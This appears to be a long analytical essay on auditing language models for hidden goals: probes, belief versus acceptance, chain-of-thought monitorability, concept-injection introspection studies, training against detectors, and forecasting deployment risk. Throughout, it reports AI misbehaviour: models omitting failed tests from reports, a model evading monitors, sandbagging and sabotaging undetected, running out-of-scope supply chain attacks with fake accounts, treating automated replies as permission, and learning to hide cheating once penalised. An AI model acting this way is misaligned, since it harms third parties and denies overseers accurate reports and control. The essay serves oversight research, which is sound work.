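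Researchers can test the first three conditions inside the model, by comparing readings with known facts and with each other. To test use, they have to intervene inside the model and observe how it then behaves. So if Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions are right, readings alone can never establish that a model has a belief. The case for beliefs in language models is also weakest on use. Friedman and Duede think recent work suggests that some internal representation meets the accuracy and uniformity conditions, but report that Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on use unclear.

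### Goals and intentions

Goals are harder to test for. Chalmers notes that researchers would need independent information about a model's goals to label examples for a goal probe, and auditors use the probe because they lack that information. Researchers can get some labels from models with planted goals, which are useful if planted goals resemble natural ones.

Under a common definition, a system wants p if it tends to act in ways that would bring about p if its beliefs were true. Inferring a goal from behaviour therefore requires assuming something about beliefs. A model that leaves a failed test out of its report may want to hide the failure, or it may want to keep the report short and believe that users don't care about that test. Auditors could distinguish these explanations by telling the model that users want every failure listed. If it still leaves the test out, the second explanation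 becomes much less plausible.

Intentions also involve commitment. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone who intends to do something has settled on doing it, resists reconsidering, and fits other plans around it. Friedman and Duede discuss a study by Iwan Williams, who asked whether two kinds of internal representation meet conditions like these. One was the function vector, which represents the task a model has picked up from a few examples in its prompt. The other was a feature that makes a particular output word more likely, such as the rhyme at the end of a line of verse. Williams found that both can have abstract content and help direct the output, and that they can concern words at least ten tokens ahead.

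Williams was less sure about commitment. When a model writing a couplet has apparently settled on one rhyme, an alternative rhyme continues to influence the words leading up to it. He took this to count against calling the representation an intention in the ordinary sense. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a plan B, and often carry out plan A in a way that leaves plan B open. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that the influence of a second rhyme is compatible with both commitment and its absence. To test for commitment, researchers could make the first rhyme slightly worse and see how readily the model abandons it.

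### Representationalism and interpretationism

Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions assume that a belief is something inside the system. Philosophers call this view representationalism and associate it with Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. It holds that to believe p is to have an internal state that represents p and plays the right causal role. On this view, looking inside a model is the obvious way to find out what it believes.

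Chalmers compares the task to a thought experiment by David Lewis, in which we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes and desires. Nobody has such knowledge of a person, but researchers can have nearly full knowledge of the computations in an AI system. Chalmers proposes using this knowledge to build a "thought log", a running list of the system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move.

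Goldstein and Levinstein also think the question will be easier for representationalists to settle, because behavioural evidence about language models is limited while we have "perfect internal access" to them. But this access is to numbers, and we still need a theory of what they represent. According to Chalmers, most such theories appeal to the information a state carries (what in the world causes it), its use (what it causes), or both, and none is close to complete. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether these guide action stably enough to be beliefs and desires.

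Interpretationists, including Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, attribute beliefs on the basis of behaviour. On Dennett's view, a system has a belief if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a more or less rational agent that has that belief. Being predictable isn't enough, since a pendulum is predictable but has no beliefs. Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist who has written about applying this view to language models, adds that any behaviour will fit some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and desires. Attributing beliefs to a system is therefore informative only if we have a standard for what a rational agent with those beliefs would do.

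According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the most serious difficulty for this view is that a small change in the wording of a question can make a language model behave very differently. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the model may have one stable goal across conversations, such as pleasing the user, and not always say what it believes. The second reply is risky because it can turn any inconsistency into evidence of a hidden goal, so anyone who gives it should also predict which inconsistencies we should see.

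The two views disagree about the meaning of S, the claim that the model has a standing goal of hiding its failures. For a representationalist, S describes a state that causes the model to hide failures. For an interpretationist, S summarises how the model behaves and would behave in a range of situations. On this second view, saying that the model will hide failures because it has the goal is a bit like saying that a glass will break because it is fragile. It gives us reason to expect more of the same, but it doesn't identify a separate cause. So an interpretationist can't cleanly separate mental states from predicted behaviour, because the present-tense claim "the model has this goal" is partly about what the model would do in situations that haven't arisen.

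On either view, what the model would do in a situation it has not met is still a prediction, because nobody has observed it. S also remains a different claim from O, that a serious hidden failure occurs in the first month. Just as a fragile glass can sit on a shelf for years without breaking, a model can have the goal without failing in this way. On the figures used earlier, half of the models with the goal get through the first month without such a failure.

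The two views can lead to different conclusions about the same model. A model might hide failures because of hundreds of separate habits, each learned from a different kind of training example, with no common state behind them. An interpretationist will say that it has the goal of hiding failures if treating it that way predicts its behaviour well enough, but a representationalist will say that it doesn't. The auditors can ignore the difference for familiar tasks, but a single state is more likely than a collection of habits to carry over to tasks unlike any in training, and is also easier to remove.

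### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede argue that current internal methods can't establish that a model has beliefs, because they can't rule out that it has some similar state instead. Bratman, for example, distinguishes believing a proposition from accepting it, which means treating it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his defence, without believing it.

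Suppose a user tells a coding model to assume that last night's backup worked. The model now represents "the backup worked", and its plans depend on that representation. The representation fits with the model's other representations, and the model may make similar assumptions in many domains. The representation would pass tests of coherence, uniformity and use, and it would also pass a test of accuracy if the backup did work. But the model may have accepted the proposition only because it was told to.

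According to Friedman and Duede, philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by varying the context. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same when the practical stakes change, while acceptance depends on the stakes. So we could ask the coding model to delete the original files. If it believes that the backup worked, it should go ahead, but if it has only accepted this, it may check first. We could also keep the stakes the same and show it a log with an error from the backup program. As researchers now use them, classifier probes don't test for either difference. Friedman and Duede think that designing a suitable dataset would itself be a research project.

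They find a parallel in a 2017 paper by John Krakauer and colleagues, who argued that neuroscience had become too absorbed in neural circuits and needed to study behaviour first. In their view, nobody would discover flight by studying only an ostrich feather. They also describe a fish that finds objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field. When two of these fish meet, each alters its field so that they don't interfere with each other. Researchers studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only after others had watched the fish catch prey that signals of this kind come mostly from other fish, whereas prey produce signals confined to a small area. When they applied localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

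This shows that a probe fitted and tested in one kind of context is poor evidence for belief over acceptance. Suppose a probe for "the backup worked" fires in 90 percent of cases where the model believes the backup worked, 85 percent where it merely accepts this, and 5 percent where it does neither. A firing probe is strong evidence that the model is treating the backup as having worked, with a likelihood ratio of 18 for belief over neither. The ratio for belief over acceptance is only about 1.06. Because the same reading can be strong evidence on one question and almost worthless on another, it would be a mistake to call internal readings weak in general.

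Behavioural tests have the same problem if the context doesn't vary. A model that has only accepted that the backup worked will say so when asked, just as a model that believes it would. Changing the stakes or evidence separates the two hypotheses, and researchers can record activations during that change as easily as they can record answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar when they rewrote evaluation prompts and checked whether the reading for evaluation awareness fell. The fish research also supports this more moderate conclusion, since researchers learned which signal to apply by watching the fish hunt, but then found a mechanism inside the fish.

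Friedman and Duede mention a difficulty with varying the context. Some philosophers think that beliefs are fragmented, so that different situations bring out different ones. If so, a model that changes its behaviour when the stakes rise may have two beliefs rather than one acceptance, and researchers would have to test it in many contexts to tell.

Friedman and Duede say that internal methods merit pursuit but are not "the whole or even the largest part of the story". Their argument gives better support for "not the whole" than for "not the largest part". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, agree that an internal component explains something only once researchers have shown its effect on what the system does. They also point out that many different algorithms can produce the same outputs, so behavioural evidence is incomplete too.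 A model that recognises tests is the worst case for a behavioural approach, because it can respond to the change of context as an honest model would. An internal reading may then be the only way to tell the two apart.

### Predicting decisions from an inferred belief

Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested a version of the interpretationist idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked whether a single number, which they interpret as a model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to many different questions about the same case. They examined only the model's outputs, not its activations.

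They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Kidney disease: the model reads a patient's profile and decides whether to recommend screening.
- Werewolf: it reads the transcript of a game in which some players have a secret role, and decides whether to vote a particular player out.
- Social science: it reads about a survey experiment and predicts which of two conditions produced the higher average.

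For each case, the model answered 16 prompts. In three, it estimated how likely the thing in question was, as a number, on a verbal scale and as a choice between ranges. In the other 13, it made yes-or-no decisions. One of these prompts specified no stakes, and the other 12 presented four levels of stakes in three ways. For example, one prompt might instruct the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10 percent. Another might state that missing a case is 9 times as bad as an unnecessary screening, and a third might offer a bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise. These three prompts are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected value, because a ratio of r to 1 implies a threshold of 1/(r + 1). A model that puts the probability at 15 percent should answer yes to all three, but no when the ratio is 4 to 1, which raises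 the threshold to 20 percent.

Smolin and Wilder wrote z for the degree of belief and assumed that the chance of a "yes" to decision j follows

log odds of "yes" = α_j + β_j × (log odds of z), with β_j > 0

Requiring β_j to be positive means that a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without some restriction of this kind on the formula, a single number could encode any pattern of answers. They estimated α and β for each prompt on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions alone and used it to predict the probability answers.

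The predictions were good for the most capable models. They accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variance in the answers, and their concordance, which extends the AUROC to answers that aren't simply yes or no, was between 0.8 and 0.95. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number or using a more flexible curve did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, predictions from one stated probability performed over 90 percent as well as predictions from all the other answers.

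In a stricter test, Smolin and Wilder checked whether the relation between belief and decision held in situations not used to fit it. They fitted it on two of the three ways of presenting the stakes and predicted decisions under the third, then did the same with domains. The predictions became much less accurate for weaker models, but the AUROC stayed close to 1 for the most capable ones, which makes it hard to dismiss their inferred beliefs as a statistical summary of one set of prompts.

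The results also bear on acceptance, although Smolin and Wilder don't discuss it. Their prompts vary the stakes while the evidence about the patient stays fixed. If a model's estimate shifted with the stakes, its decisions should switch at a different point from the one implied by the instructions. Weaker models often did switch at the wrong point, and many were more reluctant to say yes when the decision was a bet. These effects were largely absent in the strongest model, as we would expect of a belief. But the stakes were points and hypothetical costs in a prompt, so the same may not hold when a mistake has real consequences.

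A representationalist could accept all of this and still deny that the models have beliefs. Each prompt contained the full patient profile and asked for reasoning before the answer, so the model may have worked out a similar estimate 16 times without drawing on any lasting state. The method also doesn't require the beliefs to be true. And because the prompts mostly told the models what to aim for, the study provides little evidence about what they want. The method makes claims such as "the model believes this patient is probably healthy" testable, at least for one-off decisions about a yes-or-no question, but it still can't test S, which is a claim about a standing goal.

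Even the beliefs may not belong to the model as a whole. In another experiment with two of the models, Smolin and Wilder sampled five passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which passage preceded them. Answers given after one passage still helped to predict decisions made after another, but usually less well than answers given after the same passage. Longer exchanges can also change what a model says and does. Friedman and Duede cite work by Geng and colleagues in which models shifted their stated views on questions such as banning single-use plastics after reading or debating, then chose different utensils to match. What a model believes in one conversation is therefore some evidence of what it will believe in the next, but an auditor would do well to check again.

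## What a model says about its own thinking

Auditors can also read what a model writes about itself. Suppose it is fixing a program, and its chain of thought includes "This test still fails, so I'll leave it out of the summary." When asked what is going on inside it, it answers "I notice a thought about bread," and when asked how it treats users, it answers "I would never hide a failure from you."

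The note about the failing test is part of the work, and may be one of the steps that led to the summary. The remark about bread reports a present state, so it is already true or false when the model makes it. The promise is a forecast about situations that have not arisen, although it may sound like a description of a disposition that the model has found in itself. It differs from an auditor's forecast only in who makes it.

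### When the chain of thought has to carry the work

A language model produces each token by passing activations through a fixed stack of layers, each building on the results of the one before. Gemma 3 27B, one of the open models in the experiments below, has 62 layers. The early layers can use a result from the last layers only after the model has written it as a token and read it back. So if a task needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results. If the task fits into one pass through the layers, the model can settle on its answer before it writes anything, and the reasoning it then writes may have played no part in that answer.

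This argument applies to long calculations and plans, and much less to motives. A model needs many steps to find a way past a company's security but hardly any to leave a failed test out of a report, so it could act on the goal that worries the auditors without writing that goal down. A model could also, in principle, hide its intermediate results in prose that seems to be about something else, which researchers call steganography.

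A chain of thought is faithful if it gives the considerations that led to the answer. Researchers can test this by adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, confirming that the model now gives that answer more often, and checking whether its reasoning mentions the hint. If it doesn't, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. As Zou, Sun and colleagues note in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026), Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models' explanations can misstate what led to their answers.

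### The fall in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra

A safety monitor needs only enough of the model's reasoning to notice misconduct, not a complete account of it. OpenAI measures this separately as monitorability, which it defines as the extent to which a chain of thought "contains incriminating information about the model's misbehavior" (quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*).

By this measure GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's staff pushed Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations and carry out some sabotage tasks without detection.

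OpenAI also used more than 13,000 tasks to measure how well models can control their chains of thought. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, on chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning 60.9 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 percent. These rates measure control rather than unfaithful reasoning, since a model that changes its reasoning on request has misled nobody. But a model that can't control its chain of thought can't falsify it on purpose, which was a good reason to trust what GPT-5.5 Thinking wrote and is a poor reason to trust what Astra writes.

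OpenAI points out that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade. It adds that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, a model whose chain of thought reveals less would also draw fewer flags. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths.

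The difficulty of a task may still limit what a model can hide. OpenAI has seen no sign of steganography in Astra, and infers that evasion may occur mostly on tasks that need little reasoning. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, also reports that Astra cannot yet consistently hide its methods on more complex problems.

The limit on how many steps a model can take without writing text depends on the design of the network. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at the use of looped Transformers, which allow more of these steps by passing activations through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. The experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about a precedent that other companies might take much further. A model can also work through actions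 instead of its chain of thought. Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no chain of thought, only calls to software tools. Because the model can read the result of each call, it can make progress on a long task without writing any explanation.

OpenAI's November 2026 report on the next version continues the trend. In passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI states that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, and that the new models more often omit known obstacles when they report on their work. Those omissions are close to what the auditors fear, but they don't establish that the models have a goal of hiding failures.

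Incriminating reasoning is still very useful when it appears. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an investigation of the attack, said the work would have been much harder without chain-of-thought transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026).

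### Why a report needs the right cause

If the auditors ask the model whether it has a goal of hiding failures, and it would say no with or without the goal, that answer has a likelihood ratio of 1. The answer is evidence only if the goal makes a difference to it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) calls this condition grounding, meaning that the description would change if the internal state were different. A true description can fail this condition. For example, a model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model only because its developers trained it to say so.

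If the same training examples tend to produce both a goal and talk about that goal, a model's talk about the goal is some evidence that it has the goal, even though the goal doesn't cause the talk. But auditors who have already seen those examples may learn little more from the talk.

Lindsey adds that the state must influence the model's description of it internally, not through the model's earlier words. A model that has written about the sea for a page could work out that it was preoccupied with the sea by rereading the page, as anyone else could. The model must also register the state before describing it. Without this requirement, a model would count as introspecting if a researcher stimulated the word "love", asked what it was thinking about, and got the answer "love".

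### Injecting a concept and asking about it

To check a model's report about its internal state, a researcher has to know what that state is. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, therefore created the state himself. For each of 50 words, he recorded a model's activations in response to a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, added the resulting vector to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. In control trials, he added no vector. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the word, and named the right concept.

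Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials without injection, none of Anthropic's production models claimed to detect anything. Injection also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so it wasn't simply making the model agreeable.

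Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent, so a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of at least about 7, and perhaps much higher. A "no" has a ratio of about 0.8 and is nearly worthless as evidence, because the models usually answered "no" even after an injection. After Lindsey injected "ocean", one response contained a denial of detecting any thought, followed by the phrase "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

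Lindsey also tested reports about intentions. He wrote the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. By default the model called the word an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into the activations that preceded the word, the model accepted it as intentional. So the answer depended on the model's earlier activations and not just on the transcript, which is what grounding requires. The claim of intention was still false because Lindsey had written the word, which shows that a report can be sensitive to an internal state and still misdescribe what that state did.

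All these states are artificial. A model that detects an abrupt disturbance may not detect a goal it has had since training, because that goal would be part of its ordinary activity.

### What the models are detecting

Researchers have since repeated the experiment on open models to find out what triggers such a "yes". In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two very large open models. In Qwen3-235B, the detection rate ranged from about 4 to 54 percent depending on the layer, with no false alarms in 30 control trials. But when Qwen named a wrong concept, the answer was "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without reliably identifying it, and then guess.

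Some of the agreement was indiscriminate. At one setting, Qwen under injection claimed 29 percent of the time to feel as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so an effect remains to be explained, but a "yes" is weaker evidence than it seemed when ordinary controls produced no false alarms.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models specifically detect internal interventions. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but its activations were left alone. Models that had passed the original test often classified these trials as injections. When asked to choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, the models couldn't reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections. These results suggest that when a model says "yes" to an injection, its answer is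 strong evidence against an ordinary trial but does little to rule out a strange prompt.

Other results suggest that some reports contain more than a sense that something is odd. *Latent Introspection* (2026) removed the injection before asking about it and had the model pick the concept by number from a freshly shuffled list, so an urge to say "bread" would not have helped. The answers still carried information about the concept. Injecting concepts also shifted answers towards "yes" by 21.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.24 for noise of the same size.

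Zou and colleagues kept the text fixed and injected a concept at one of ten marked positions. Three small open models picked the right position in 44 to 66 percent of trials on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The team used only the concepts that had worked best in calibration, so these rates overstate the models' general accuracy. One model with one set of labels also named a position in most of the trials without an injection.

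Zou and colleagues also found that two kinds of attention heads, the components that move information between positions, affect these reports. "Gate" heads influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer help select the position it reports. When the gate heads were reset to their values from a run without injection, the model mostly stopped reporting positions, even if the router heads still supplied the right information. A model's output can therefore deny a change even when the model holds the information needed to report it.

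Training affects how accurately a model reports injections. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B, before any training as an assistant, claimed an injection about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one. At a fairly low injection strength, the finished assistant gave no false alarms but detected only 10.8 percent of injections. The researchers suspected that training had taught it to deny having thoughts, so they removed the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests. Detection rose to 63.8 percent and false alarms to 7.3 percent. On these figures, the likelihood ratio of a denial (its probability with an injection divided by its probability without one) is 0.89 for the finished assistant and 0.39 for the altered version.

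### The charge of inconsistency

*The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) argues that people who dismiss a model's testimony about itself on principle rarely apply the principle consistently. On most subjects we treat AI systems as informants rather than instruments. We challenge their answers, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive. We even take a model seriously when it says it is unsure, because that is useful. Yet we discard its remarks about feelings or experience, which might create moral obligations if they were true. Petruzella proposes evaluating these remarks by the procedures we use for other testimony, which doesn't require believing them.

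He also describes a "credibility trap", in which any way of training a model affects its testimony about whether it is conscious. If developers train it to deny or to claim consciousness, that testimony is suspect.

Researchers have good reason to treat a model's statements on different subjects differently when they can check some and not others, though rejecting a statement purely because of its subject is unfair. They can compare a model's stated confidence with its error rate, or its report of an injected concept with a record of the injection, but they have no comparable check on a report of experience. Training can make testimony more informative in one respect while suppressing it in another, so its effect has to be measured case by case. Macar and colleagues found that training on preferences between pairs of answers made reports track injections in the first place, and that it worked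 with every kind of data they tried.

People arguing about AI risk often treat a model's confession as revealing and its friendliness as a mere product of training. This can be consistent, because the confession appears despite the training. But a model may also confess because the prompt resembles a story about a treacherous machine. Anyone who relies on a confession needs some idea of how often models confess to a goal they don't have.

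### Asking a model what it would do

Many safety tests consist of questions about what a model would do in hypothetical situations. One question in the TrustLLM test suite casts the model as a babysitter who must choose between exposing the child to a potentially lethal situation and keeping the child safe and entertained. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that good answers to such questions reveal little about agents, which are language models embedded in software that feeds them information and carries out their commands.

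Suppose a model reads a short paragraph in a questionnaire saying that its developer will retire it tomorrow and that it can secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it will. An agent in the same position would receive chat messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a list of files, and a cheerful email that mentions tomorrow's upgrade in passing. It would have to notice the opportunity and then act on it through a series of commands. The two cases differ in the inputs, the available actions, the interaction with the environment and the processing inside the model, so the questionnaire answer is informative about the agent only if the behaviour stays the same despite these differences.

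A questionnaire also depends on whether the model can predict what it would do in other circumstances, and whether it reports those predictions truthfully. Some evidence suggests that models can make such predictions. Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model given the same training on that behaviour. Singh and colleagues note that Binder's team had fine-tuned the models to do this, and that a model might succeed by simulating its own response. A model can reproduce a short prompt in full, but not a week of work with files and emails it has never seen, so simulation should work best for short prompts.

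A model may understand the rules and still break them. Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it in simulated computer networks. According to Financial Express, the institute said that the model often recognised the scope of the task in its reasoning and went beyond it anyway. The model might well have answered correctly if asked which targets were in scope.

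Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and the question empirical. The natural way to settle it is to score a model's statements about its own conduct as we would anyone's forecasts. A single deliberately hidden failure would refute "I would never hide a failure from you", while auditors would have to check a stated rate of hiding failures, such as 2 percent, against the logs of many tasks. A good record would make the model's forecasts useful for similar tasks, even if nobody knew how the model arrived at them.

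### Training against a reading

A developer with a reading that detects misconduct may be tempted to train the model until the reading no longer detects any. In the first audit, 100 of 1,000 models had the goal of hiding failures, and a model that passed the probe had a 2.4 percent chance of having that goal.

Now suppose the developer trains all 1,000 models until the probe stops firing. A model can meet this condition by losing the goal or by keeping it without showing the sign that the probe detects. If 40 models lose the goal and 60 keep it without showing the sign, every model passes. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and 6 percent of the models that pass have the goal, down from 10 percent before training. A developer who still takes a pass to mean a 2.4 percent chance of the goal underestimates the risk by more than half. The same reasoning applies to chains of thought and self-reports.

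The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a similar result from an OpenAI experiment in March 2025. OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor another model's reasoning during training. That model openly wrote things like "Let's hack", and in one case it replaced a function it was supposed to write with a line that always returned "true". When the researchers penalised such thoughts, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

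It can be hard to tell whether training has removed a problem or hidden it. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), researchers trained the model o3 to reason about rules against scheming before it acted. Its rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. OpenAI cautioned that the models might have become better at recognising tests, and that its results depended on the models' written reasoning being trustworthy.

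Yudkowsky and Soares expect any plan that relies on reading an AI's mind to fail because of this problem. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, part of their book's online supplement, they write that training an AI to stop setting off a "bad thought" detector might hide the thoughts rather than stop them. They think a mature AI would get more of what it wants by subverting its operators, and that the abilities that help it find other advantages would help it find this one. Engineers who heard the alarm would have no way to fix the underlying preference. They could stop, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that everyone would.

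The strongest reply is that developers don't have to train against the alarm. They can keep it out of training and use it to decide whether to release a model, what to restrict, and where to look for the cause. If the alarm leads a developer to faulty training examples, like those behind Opus 4.6's replies in Russian, the developer can correct them without rewarding the model for a different reading. Companies do sometimes pause development. Bensinger reports that OpenAI paused some of its model development in August 2026, partly to make sure it could monitor its models.

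This reply is more convincing for faults with a traceable cause than for a preference that comes with capability itself, which is the case Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Keeping the alarm out of training doesn't fully protect it either. Suppose a team builds ten versions of a model, changing the data each time, and releases one that passes. If all ten had the goal and the alarm had an independent 20 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one passed would be 89 percent. The team can guard against this by considering its failed attempts when it interprets the pass, and by saving a different kind of reading until it has chosen a version.

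## How forecasts of a model's behaviour are made

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how often it will hide failures, or do something worse, once people are using it. Test results can't answer this alone, because they describe situations that testers set up before release. Forecasters bridge the gap in three main ways, and each adds an assumption to the data:

- Extrapolating from tests to use assumes that users will put the model in similar situations and that it will respond in the same way.
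- Extrapolating a measured rate to rare cases assumes that the rare cases continue a pattern visible in the common ones.
- Arguing from theory, for instance that most goals give a system a reason to seek resources, assumes that the system is the kind of agent the theory describes.

### An unrequested attack in 29.2 percent of runs

The last section's figure of 29.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra's attacks on targets outside its assignment comes from a test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran before the model's release and described in September 2026. Nobody had asked for these supply chain attacks, which put malicious code into software that other people's programs depend on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

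OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which AISI gave Astra hard cybersecurity challenges that previous attempts had failed to solve, in an environment where internet access appeared to be on by accident. The network was simulated, with other language models making up the result of every command. AISI had also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block this kind of activity. Astra created fake identities, built trust with legitimate contributions to the simulated project, and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

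To turn this observation into a forecast about deployment, we need at least two more numbers:

rate in use = (share of tasks that resemble the test) × (rate of attacks on those tasks) × (share of attacks that get past the safeguards)

Suppose that one task in 10,000 resembles the test and that the released model's safeguards stop 99 percent of attacks. The forecast is then 0.0001 × 0.292 × 0.01, or about 3 attacks per 10 million tasks. Only the 29.2 percent comes from AISI's test, which didn't measure the other two factors, so their values here are invented. The share of tasks that resemble the test also varies between settings. Few customers give a model a nearly impossible hacking challenge along with internet access, but AI companies and testing institutes have done so, and several of 2026's attacks on real organisations began in their evaluations.

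The rate of attacks also depends on the instructions. OpenAI's system card, which came out before AISI's post, reports the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12 percent presumably differs from the 29.2 percent because the tests or the ways of counting were different. That difference matters less to a forecaster than the 30-fold drop caused by changing the instructions.

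The ranking of the models depends on the test. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking challenges, and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the model had no authority to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target this test, although its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they come up in other tasks. Astra may have learned to leave the infrastructure around a test alone without learning to respect boundaries in general. AISI's figure counts completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness, so a more capable model could score higher without being more willing to attack.

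Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs on AISI's ordinary cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Sol's rate of crossing boundaries has been 6.3, 12.6 or 55.4 percent, depending on the situation and on what the testers counted. None of these is Sol's general rate of cheating, which may not exist.

A forecast about deployment also assumes that Astra would behave the same way on a real network. Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. But OpenAI points out that, in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they took out-of-scope actions.

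There is also some evidence from a live network. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total on simulated company networks with real internet access. Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way in, though OpenAI notes that the agents had no explicit rules for using the internet. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply chain attack in the same incident. The incident suggests that models don't attempt such attacks only in simulations, but it doesn't show how often Astra would attempt one.

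Forecasts about a model's successors also assume that the next model will be like the current one. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into its hardest simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

### When a model recognises a test

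Evaluation awareness can make a model behave differently in the very situations that supply the forecaster's data. Suppose the model in our audit suspects a test in 60 percent of audit tasks but only 1 percent of real ones. It hides failures in 0.5 percent of tasks when it suspects a test and in 5 percent when it doesn't. The audit will then find a rate of about

0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.3%

while the rate in use will be almost 5 percent. Running more audit tasks won't help, because the auditors will only measure the 2.3 percent more precisely.

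A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that would be careful with real servers may be careless with ones it believes are fake. Santos-Grueiro adds that evaluation awareness needn't be strategic. A model may respond to the regularities of test prompts because its training left it fragile, or it may use them to pursue different aims in different contexts. The two look the same within a test, but we would expect a fragile model to fail more or less haphazardly in use and a strategic one to fail where it has something to gain.

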